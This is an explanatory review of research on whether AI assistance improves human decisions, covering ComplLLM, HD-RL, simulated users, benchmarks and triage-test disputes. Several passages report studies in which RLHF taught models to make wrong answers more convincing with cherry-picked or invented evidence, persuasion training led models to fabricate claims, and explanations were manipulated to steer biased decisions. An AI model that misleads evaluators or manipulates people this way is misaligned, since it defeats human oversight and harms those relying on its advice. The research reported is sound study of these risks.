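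Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be right where they are unsure. They estimate that this raises joint accuracy by up to 9% compared with an AI trained for its own accuracy. They derived the estimate from assumptions about behaviour and from data on human accuracy and confidence, and nobody has yet made decisions with the system. One clear danger is that it would agree with people who are confident but wrong, such as someone who is sure that their headache is only tension when it isn't.

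Rewarding a model for human approval can teach it to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human evaluations. People who had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten to judge each program, approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after training, but its correctness barely changed. In one version of the passage task, when the model got a question wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of the answers from before training and 65% of those from after. The model had learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

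People can also approve of advice that leads them to a bad decision. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 people who asked shopping chatbots about products whose features they could not see. One chatbot had learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome, such as whether a television had the resolution the buyer needed.

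| | Rated at once | Rated after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Payoff (1 is best, 0 is no purchase, -1 is an unsuitable product) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. With the first chatbot, they would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

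### ComplLLM: rewarding what the recommendation left out

Guo and colleagues designed ComplLLM for cases where someone has a recommendation and a text that may contain more information. For example, a doctor might have a vision model's estimate of the chance of heart problems and a radiologist's written report. ComplLLM is meant to identify the findings in the report that matter most given the estimate.

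The researchers first turn the texts into lists of findings, as described earlier for estimating complementary information value. A statistical model then estimates the probability of the outcome given the recommendation and any combination of findings. For each past case, the researchers search for the smallest set of findings that gives the largest increase in payoff over using the recommendation alone. If no findings increase the payoff, the set is empty.

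Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The vision model estimates a 30% chance of a heart problem, so the best guess is that there is none, but a blood test later reveals one. The report mentions an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The enlarged heart alone raises the probability from 30% to 42%, the fluid alone raises it to 55%, and the two together raise it to 65%. The fluid alone changes the best guess, so the smallest useful set contains only the fluid.

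Guo and colleagues first fine-tune a language model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce these sets. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the desired output. The model sees the report and the recommendation but not the outcome. Reinforcement learning then improves it with the reward

reward = (payoff with the named findings - payoff without them) / (payoff with the target set - payoff without it)

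In the example, the model scores 1 if it names the fluid and 0 if it names only the enlarged heart. It also scores 0 if it names any finding that is absent from the report, which discourages it from inventing findings. If the target set is empty, the model scores 1 for naming nothing and 0 otherwise.

With this payoff, the target set contains findings only when the recommendation alone would have led to the wrong guess. The model therefore also learns to predict when the recommendation is wrong, and a reader could take the mere appearance of a finding as a warning.

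To test whether the method finds missing information, the researchers built a recommendation that left out two known findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. ComplLLM identified which reports contained these findings with an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.42 for the same language model given only instructions. The researchers then applied the method to three real tasks, and the table shows the accuracy of the existing recommendation and the best accuracy attainable by adding ComplLLM's findings.

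| Task | Recommendation alone | With ComplLLM's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart problems | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| Judging whether a chatbot's reply is toxic | 84.7% | 87.8% |
| Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 62.7% | 69.2% |

Two physicians reviewed the findings for six patients and thought most of them made medical sense. But ComplLLM missed one patient's history of heart problems, which one physician thought was relevant. In another case, a physician thought the findings merely agreed with the original prediction.

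When Guo and colleagues added back the rare findings that the method leaves out, the estimated gain was close to zero on all three tasks. In two of the tasks, that gain is averaged over thousands of cases, so a rare finding could still matter a great deal to a few patients.

### The content moderation study

Guo and colleagues tested ComplLLM with 232 people in the United States. Each participant read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic. They always saw an existing judgement from one demographic group of annotators, and they got a different kind of additional help with each set of seven conversations. One kind was a direct prediction, "toxic" or "not toxic", from a language model trained to make the best use of the conversation and the existing judgement.

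| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Patterns chosen without regard to the existing judgement | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Direct prediction | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| ComplLLM's signals | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

ComplLLM's signals were short descriptions such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative". They raised accuracy by 11 points. The direct predictions did not raise it, although an ideal reasoner would have gained at least as much from the predictions as from the signals. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may need information in a form they can interpret before they can use it.

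This is plausible, but the 49.8% needs explaining first. The existing judgement was correct 84.7% of the time across the dataset, and the researchers drew the conversations at random, so anyone who copied it should have scored about 85%. The participants must have overruled it very often, and they apparently treated the direct prediction the same way. The experiment therefore shows that a second label does not help people who already disregard the first. People who trusted the labels might have gained more from the prediction than from the signals.

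Participants may have disregarded the labels because of what "correct" meant here. A reply counted as toxic if most of the dataset's annotators had called it toxic. Someone who finds a rude reply harmless isn't necessarily missing a fact, and they learn from a contradicting label only that others disagree. A signal such as "promotes violence" gives them an idea of what the annotators objected to. Participants may therefore have learned the annotators' standard rather than noticed something new in the conversation. This would still be useful to a moderator applying a company's rules, but it is different from learning a fact about the case, such as that a patient has fluid around the lungs.

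The presentation also differed, since ComplLLM's signals came with an excerpt from the reply and a one-sentence explanation, while the direct prediction was only a label. A fairer comparison would have added an excerpt and explanation to the prediction too. Even with ComplLLM's signals, participants scored about 24 points less than they could have by copying the judgement on the screen.

### HD-RL: rewarding correct human decisions

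ComplLLM's reward assumes an ideal reasoner who makes the best use of each finding. HD-RL, the method in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, instead bases its reward on a prediction of what real people will do. The main task was to judge whether a short text came from a person or an AI. Half of the texts were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half were versions of the same posts that GPT-5.4 wrote from summaries.

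The explanations are short lists of hints that begin with "Look for", such as one about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", and they do not state a verdict. The researchers had three leading models write hints and showed the hints to volunteers on a public website. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people, who were right only 51.3% of the time.

If x is the text, y its true source, e the explanation and a the person's answer, the aim is to maximise

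J(θ) = E[ P_H(a = y | x, e) ]

Here θ is the adjustable settings of the model that writes the explanations, and P_H is the probability that a person from the target population gives a certain answer. The model should write explanations that maximize the share of people who choose the right answer, averaged over all the texts.

Asking people about every explanation the model tries during training would take too long, so the researchers used the decisions they had collected to train a predictor, S, that estimates how likely people are to answer "AI" after reading a given text and explanation. Given two explanations of the same text, S picked the one that had led to more correct answers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each explanation had received only about four decisions, so chance often determined which one appeared better.

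The model, Qwen 3.6, then wrote eight explanations for each new text and received the reward

log S(a = y | x, e)

minus small penalties for length and for straying too far from its original way of writing. Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% earns as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. This makes the model concentrate on explanations that would mislead almost everyone. The reward uses the true source of the text, but the model itself never sees it, so it has to recognise AI writing before it can give useful hints.

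### The randomised test

The researchers tested the result on 678 new texts with 1,277 people, who made 14,789 decisions. Each person saw explanations from only one source, or none. The accuracy figures are estimates that adjust for differences among people and among texts.

| Explanations shown | All texts | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
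| From the untrained model, with examples of helpful explanations | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| From a model trained on people's preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| From a model trained for its own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| From HD-RL with simulated decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| From HD-RL with human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The model trained for its own accuracy identified 85.6% of texts correctly, but people who read its explanations were right only 54.7% of the time, so the explanations conveyed very little of the information the model had.

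Training on preferences produced explanations that people liked more. In a separate comparison, people preferred this model's explanations to untrained ones 62% of the time. But the preferences contained almost no information about which explanations were useful. When one explanation of an AI-written text pointed towards AI and another towards a human, people preferred the correct one only 50.8% of the time. They tended to prefer an explanation that was much longer than the alternative.

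The test of simulated decisions isolates the effect of the training data's source, because the researchers changed nothing else. They asked Qwen 3.6 to act as a participant and make another 21,263 decisions. It was right 76.4% of the time, whereas people given the same kind of explanations had scored close to chance. Since Qwen could already recognise much of the AI writing, its decisions were a poor guide to which hints would help someone who couldn't.

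Simulated people are sometimes more helpful in training. Liang and colleagues also used a language model to play the shopper and rate the chatbot, and their method still helped real buyers. Their simulated shopper could not see the products' features, so it lacked the same facts that a real shopper lacks. It is easy to hide a table of features from a language model, but much harder to remove its knowledge of how AI writing looks.

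HD-RL also improved accuracy on a second task, in which people read short speeches from the US Congress and judged whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers collected 11,615 decisions for training and tested the trained model with 480 people and 300 new speeches. Accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with explanations from the untrained model given examples of helpful explanations, and 61.7% with HD-RL's explanations.

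The conditions of the main test did not all run at the same time, so some of the differences between them could be due to different people visiting the website at different times. This is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 8 points, especially since a similar gap appeared in the second task.

### What the readers gained

The main change in HD-RL's explanations seems to be which kind of writer they suggest. Hints about typos or slang suggest a human, and hints about smooth, balanced sentences suggest an AI. When GPT-5.4 classified the explanations this way, 81% of HD-RL's explanations for AI texts suggested an AI writer, compared with less than 40% of those from every other source.

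In the initial decisions about AI texts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation pointed towards AI and 37.3% of the time when it pointed towards a human. If HD-RL had changed only how often its explanations pointed the right way, we would expect an accuracy on AI texts of

0.81 × 65.3% + 0.19 × 37.3% ≈ 60%

The actual figure was 60.8%, so the direction of the hints could account for nearly all of the accuracy on AI texts, even if no individual hint became more informative. This is only a rough check, because explanations may have pointed towards AI more often for texts that were easier to recognise anyway.

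On this reading, HD-RL taught the model to pass on its own verdict as hints. Readers gain information they lacked, since they could not tell where the text came from, but a plain statement that the text is probably AI-written would convey the same verdict more clearly. No group in the test saw such a statement, so we do not know whether the hints were better than the bare answer. The moderation study suggests that they might be, but its participants had reason to treat a label as just another opinion, whereas it is a matter of fact whether a Reddit post predates ChatGPT.

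The predictor of human decisions also overestimated how accurate people would be with explanations from HD-RL, which was trained to score well with that predictor. It predicted that people would be right 71% of the time, but they were right 64% of the time. It did not overestimate accuracy for any of the other three trained models. This result would be expected from training against an imperfect predictor, because some explanations will score well only because of the predictor's mistakes. Longer training could widen the gap, so researchers would need to keep collecting new human decisions.

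So far, both methods have improved human decisions only on tasks with two possible answers and many cases where the correct answer is known. People with HD-RL's help were still about 22 points less accurate than a model working alone, so a company that only wanted to detect AI writing would do better to use the model's answer. The methods are more promising where a person has to make the decision, as with the sudden headache, but training data would be much harder to obtain. Researchers can't give thousands of patients explanations of unknown quality to see who goes to hospital. They could use invented cases, as in the Oxford trial, but people might respond differently to real symptoms.

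### Steering people elsewhere

HD-RL rewards explanations that lead people to answer y, where y is the true answer. If a company instead set y to the answer that earned the most money, the rest of the method would work unchanged.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, demonstrated this with explanations like SHAP's, which give each input a number. They trained models on 272 people's decisions to predict human behaviour on four tasks, including estimating someone's income and judging whether a defendant would reoffend. They then adjusted random numbers until the model predicted that people would make the decision the researchers had chosen. The only restriction was that the numbers together had to support the AI's actual recommendation.

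Manipulated explanations that steered people toward the best available estimate of the truth made them more accurate on three of the four tasks. Explanations that steered people toward rating men as high earners and women as low earners, or Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to, made their decisions less fair than standard explanations did. In both cases, participants found the manipulated explanations as transparent and useful as the standard ones. Neither version described how the AI had reached its prediction, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence that people understood the AI better.

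Written explanations offer more freedom to mislead. In a preregistered experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) compared false labels on news headlines with false labels explained by GPT-3. It found that deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones. Training can strengthen this kind of influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training a model specifically to persuade can make it substantially more persuasive on political issues.

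A model rewarded only for changing someone's mind may also start to invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for making a juror more confident of guilt. With a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The jurors and the judge that counted invented claims were all language models, and human jurors might have been harder to fool. Training the prosecutor to recognise invented claims did not reliably make it more honest. Combining instructions about acceptable arguments with a penalty for unacceptable ones gave the best compromise between honesty and persuasion.

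HD-RL's reward contains no such penalty, so a false hint earns as much as a true one if it is equally likely to lead people to the right answer. Readers can check whether a quoted phrase appears in the text, but most can't check whether such phrases are typical of AI. ComplLLM is safer in this respect because it gives no reward for findings absent from the source.

True findings can also mislead, depending on which ones the model selects. If someone replaced the real outcomes in ComplLLM's training data with the ones they wanted people to believe, the model would learn to pick true findings that favoured those outcomes and leave out the rest. A reader who checked every finding against the report would see nothing wrong. To detect the bias, someone would have to compare many people's decisions with the real outcomes.

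## Can benchmarks, ratings or simulated users stand in for people?

Comparing people's decisions with real outcomes is slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), each conversation between a person and a chatbot cost $5 to $7, while each conversation with a simulated user, a language model playing the person, cost about ten cents. Developers therefore often use simulated users, or leave the user out and report benchmark scores. When they involve people, they may ask only how much people liked the answers.

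A substitute can be useful even if its numbers are wrong. If users always scored 40 points below the model they were using, a hospital could still choose between two chatbots by their benchmark scores. But it couldn't tell from the scores whether either chatbot helps patients more than an internet search would.

### Benchmarks

The Oxford team compared its trial results with the same models' scores on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, the models did better on the exam questions than with users in 26 of 30 comparisons. In some of these, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

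Part of this gap probably comes from the format, since exam questions list possible answers, while participants had to name the conditions themselves. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that saying the models do better "alone" is also somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a closer comparison by using the same 396 questions throughout. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. For each question, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B were right alone, how often people were right alone, and how often people were right after a conversation with one of the models.

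The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the gap between them. Without users, GPT-4o was on average 25 points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the model and 5 points if they tried the question themselves first.

The model's accuracy on a question was much worse at predicting whether users would get that question right. The correlation between the two was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had been as accurate as the model on every question, so small samples do not explain the low figure. Taking account of how people did alone raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63. The model's accuracy had a correlation of about 0.27 with augmentation, the difference between people's accuracy with the model and alone. That figure is harder to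 interpret, because the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either.

The researchers also found that letting the model answer in its own words is an easy way to make the benchmark more realistic. When the model had to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, its scores differed from users' scores by 21 points on average. Free-form answers reduced the difference to 10 points.

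Much of what remained came from how people asked. Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, in that the user copied the question almost exactly, the model answered it and the user accepted the answer. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which a user ended up with the wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these. In most of the others it gave no clear answer, often because the user had asked a vaguer question or left out a necessary number. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. These problems need different remedies, but they can't be told apart from a benchmark score.

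### Simulated users who know too much

A simulated user can at least hold a conversation. The Oxford team replaced its participants with a language model told to act as the patient, use everyday words, keep its messages short and not use medical knowledge. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for people using the same chatbots.

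A model told not to use medical knowledge still has it. If it knows what a brain bleed is, it will probably recognise the right suggestion in a list of three, even while playing someone who wouldn't. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* reports the same problem with its simulated readers, who were much better than people at spotting AI-written text. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users* (2026) cites other examples, including simulated participants who answer more accurately than people and simulated pupils who know too much.

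This is a serious problem for measuring complementary information, because the test depends on what the user lacks. Suppose real people get 40% of cases right alone and 60% with a chatbot, while simulated users get 70% alone and 75% with it. The simulation would show augmentation of 5 points instead of 20. It could also overestimate augmentation, if simulated users did as badly as people alone but were better at picking out good advice. So even if we know that simulated users are too capable, we can't tell whether they make a chatbot look more or less helpful than it is.

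Simulated users also behave differently from people in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight, using the same AI agent throughout. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of messages from simulated users played by GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulated users also tended to give details such as an order number without being asked. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

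A test with a simulated patient who volunteers everything relevant would miss one of the main problems in the Oxford trial, that people don't know what to mention. A chatbot would gain little by asking such a patient good questions, and could even score lower if the test penalised long conversations.

Average results can also hide large errors. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to that average. But it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and in only 39.0% of attempts at those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of these differences would appear even with a perfect simulated user,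 because the researchers graded each task using only five simulated runs. If the agent failed all five partly through bad luck, it would tend to do better in any new test.

The agent's success also depended on who was using it. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. The simulated users gave one success rate for everybody, so they couldn't have revealed this difference. On a larger set of tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the user.

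### Better simulators

Chang and colleagues tried to correct these faults by fine-tuning GPT-4o on real users' conversations about 237 questions, then had the fine-tuned model play the user on the other 159. The table shows how well each method predicted real users' accuracy on those 159 questions.

| Method | Correlation, users of GPT-4o | Correlation, users of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone in its own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
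| Simulated user with instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user fine-tuned on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without fine-tuning, the simulated user predicted people's results less well than the model's own accuracy did, even though simulating the conversation took more computation. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, mainly because the simulated user began to make mistakes, but for Llama it predicted only slightly better than asking the model the question directly. The new questions came from the same subjects as the old ones, and the users came from the same study. The experiment did not test whether the simulated user can predict how people will do with a new model, which a developer would want to know.

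Dou and colleagues gave the simulated user a detailed profile of a real person, including message length, feedback style and grasp of the subject. They had 107 people talk to nine chatbots, either to get help with a mathematics problem or to write a document, and rate the experience. They averaged the ratings for each chatbot and type of task. Profiles raised the correlation between the simulated and real averages from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

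These are among the best results for any simulator, but the researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user then re-enacted. The profile could therefore contain some of what the simulation was supposed to predict, such as that the person found the explanations hard to follow. The main correlations are also with people's ratings, not with whether they solved the problem.

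Another option is to train a model from the start to write like a user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants scored substantially worse with models that Naous and colleagues had trained on real users' messages, and attributes this to greater realism. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested one of these models, it behaved less like their participants than most general-purpose models did. The agent also succeeded less often with it, which they attributed to the simulator's trouble following complicated instructions. A lower score is therefore not in itself evidence of realism, since an agent will also fail if the simulated customer forgets which flight they wanted.

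Researchers therefore need to check simulators, but existing checks miss many faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulated user, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Of four published methods for judging simulators, two detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed the simulated user's favouring of a particular agent, although this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they also chose the faults, so it might do less well on faults chosen by others. When they applied it to six simulators, the one that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like real users.

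Agreement among several simulators is not enough either, since they can share the same error. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, used six language models to predict how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions. About 58% of the variation in the models' errors was common to all six. Much of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between two countries. Disagreement among the models was a better warning of errors in these comparisons than in estimates for a single country.

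By analogy, a simulator may be better at comparing two chatbots than at measuring how much either one helps, if its faults affect both equally. They would not if one chatbot asked for missing symptoms and the other relied on the user to volunteer them. Even in the survey data, when Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, 54.8% of the remaining comparisons that could be settled were off by more than ten percentage points. A little human data was more useful, since correcting the estimates with real answers from seven countries reduced the average error in the other five from 19.4 to 12.9 points.

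Simulated users are more trustworthy for finding faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, and found failures when they played down their symptoms. The developers fixed the problems before releasing the revised safety features or expanding the services. The simulated user doesn't have to be typical, because a dangerous reply is worth fixing if a real patient could plausibly send the same message.

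### Ratings

Asking people for ratings avoids the problem of simulating them, but people can only rate what they notice. In the examples discussed earlier, users preferred an assistant that asked questions even though its answers were faulty just as often, and shoppers were equally satisfied with a good and a bad chatbot until they learned what they had bought, after which they rated the good one higher. Ratings may therefore be a better guide in areas where people soon find out whether the advice worked.

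In *SimulatorArena*, Dou and colleagues had 18 chatbots each tutor simulated students on 50 math problems, and a language model rated the conversations. Chatbots with higher ratings generally had students who reached the right answer more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.74, but among the ten highest-rated chatbots the correlation was close to zero. For example, GPT-4.1 was rated 8.87 out of 10 and its students got 76% of the problems right, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was rated 8.70 and its students got 90% right. With 50 problems per chatbot, some of these differences are due to chance. A buyer could use the ratings to rule out a bad tutor but not to choose among good ones, which is usually the choice a buyer needs to make.

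Individual ratings also vary a lot. Of 34 pairs of real people who worked on the same problem with the same chatbot, more than half gave ratings that differed by over one point.

In the customer service study, users' ratings had almost no relation to the benchmark's automatic check, which tests whether the agent left the company's records exactly as it should have. Users considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and in about two thirds of those that passed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what people care about. They may be right, since the check can fail an agent for a different but acceptable solution. But customers can't see the company's records, so they might be satisfied with a conversation in which the agent booked the wrong flight.

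Replacing human raters with a model adds another error. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on seeming human and being worth using again, but slightly lower on completing the task.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Even a test without users can give very different results depending on how the model has to answer. In the ChatGPT Health test described earlier, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For each case, it had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor the problem at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), with C meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It could use only the information in the message, and had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question.

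Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of this result depends on the format. They point out that the 52% comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, with 16 variations of each. ChatGPT Health's answer was not urgent enough in 28 of the 32 asthma variations and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis variations, or 33 of 64 overall.

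In their first experiment, the researchers tested five other models on cases written with AI help. When the models had to choose a letter for an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Both recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in either format.

The second experiment used 60 of the original cases and six models, and changed the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately.

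| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all cases | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original restrictions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, the models did worse on the emergencies when they could answer freely. They typically advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted every free-text answer to a letter, and they scored this kind of advice as C. About 60% of all the free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A doctor reviewed 23 answers without knowing how the models had scored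 them, rated 20 as safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma cases required the emergency department. The review relied on this one doctor, who was also an author of the paper.

The reply is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that the forced letter caused ChatGPT Health's failures. The researchers tested other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, and in the second experiment, removing the original format worsened the scores for emergencies. The original test still shows that ChatGPT Health often rated asthma attacks as less urgent than the case writers did.

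Neither study included a patient, so neither shows whether advice such as "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is safe in practice. It may be safe for someone who owns a ketone meter and uses it, but someone else might remember only that they have until tonight. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask questions and receive answers written in advance. That would test whether the model obtains the missing facts, without the need for a simulated patient, but not whether a real patient would follow its advice.

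### Testing people and models together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluation should measure how much better people do with an AI, rather than mainly whether the AI can outperform them. They worry that benchmarks that test models alone steer developers towards replacing human workers and give little credit for abilities such as asking useful questions or helping someone learn. They cite Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), who make a similar argument on economic grounds and suggest randomised trials and permanent leaderboards for people working with AI. One can accept the case for measuring people and models together without sharing their view of the labour market.

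Their proposal has three tiers. Tests of the model alone, which are fast and cheap, would screen for basic ability. Substitutes for people, such as simulated users, would help developers compare designs. Studies with real participants would test systems close to release, or establish how well people and models do together in a new field. For medicine, the Oxford team of Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) goes further. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, they compare chatbots to new drugs and call for testing with real users before deployment.

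Cost is a weak objection to testing with people when the tasks are simple. All 909 conversations in *SimulatorArena* cost around $10,000, which is very little for a company developing a leading model. The objection is stronger when the outcome is someone's health, since the Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients and still could not rule out a small benefit. To address cost, Kulveit and colleagues say researchers could share testing platforms and recruit participants through commercial services, as drug companies do for clinical trials.

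People also vary, which makes results harder to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues suggest having the same participants work under several conditions and measuring their existing skill at using AI. Such tests are partly meant to reveal this variation, because a chatbot that helps only experienced users is a poor choice for the general public.

Speed is a harder problem. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024, but the study did not appear in *Nature Medicine* until February 2026, when all three models were out of date. Kulveit and colleagues answer that simulated users can guide development between human trials, though they accept that simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and the diversity of real users. But developers might then discard good designs before any person had tried them. For example, a chatbot that draws out forgotten symptoms has no advantage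 with a simulated patient who forgets nothing, so it might never reach the third tier.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a check that would catch some of these mistakes. Developers would compare many systems using simulated users, then have people try the same systems on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This takes days or weeks rather than a year if researchers already know the answers to the tasks. People would have to try some of the systems that did badly in simulation as well as the winners, because otherwise the chatbot with the good questions could be rejected before anyone used it.

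## How should a study be designed to show that a model supplied what was missing?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot helps members of the public decide how urgently a headache needs care. Participants read descriptions of past patients, some of whom turned out to have a bleed around the brain, and choose between staying at home and going to an emergency department. People with the chatbot may choose better because they learned something they didn't know, copied its answer or spent longer on the case, so the study has to be designed to distinguish these explanations.

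### The decision, the payoff and the participants

The researchers first have to define a good decision. They might deduct 20 points for staying at home with a bleed and 1 point for an unnecessary trip to hospital. Going is the better choice whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Participants also need to know these penalties. If the instructions ask only for correct answers, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a bleed will reasonably stay at home, and the researchers will score this as a bad decision.

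Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, propose testing whether a perfect reasoner could work out the best choice from what the researchers told participants. They examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI, and only 10 passed this test in at least one condition. In their example, people decide whether to book flights without knowing how common delays are. Someone who books too many delayed flights may be reasoning well from a wrong guess about delays.

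The headache study can't give everyone this kind of background, because it partly measures whether people know how often sudden headaches come from bleeding. The researchers should explain the payoffs to everyone but give the medical facts to only one group. They then can't describe mistakes in the other groups as poor reasoning, because those participants may not have known the facts.

Researchers should also ask participants how likely a bleed is, before and after they use the chatbot. Someone who answers 30% and still stays at home has the relevant information but isn't acting on it, while someone who answers 1% either never received it or didn't believe it.

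The choice of participants also affects the result, since nurses might recognise most of the bleeds without help and leave the chatbot little to add. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to measure participants' expertise and their experience with AI before assigning them to groups.

### The unaided judgement

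Researchers can ask people for an answer both before and after they see the model's, as in the Chinese trial of health scenarios. Comparing the two answers shows who corrected a mistake and who gave up a right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also rated their confidence both times.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared answering before seeing the AI's analysis with seeing the analysis first. They asked 70 American physicians to diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and revised their answers. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. Their choices of final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. The other group saw the AI's analysis first and scored 85%, but because they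 gave no earlier answers, the study can't show how often the AI led them away from a correct one.

Having participants answer before they use the model has drawbacks, however. Part of the 7-point rise may come from looking at the case a second time, since no group revised its answers without the AI. The first answer can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses supplies less new information. Answering first can also change how people use a model. In *ChatBench*, a stronger model gave its users a smaller advantage when they tried the question first.

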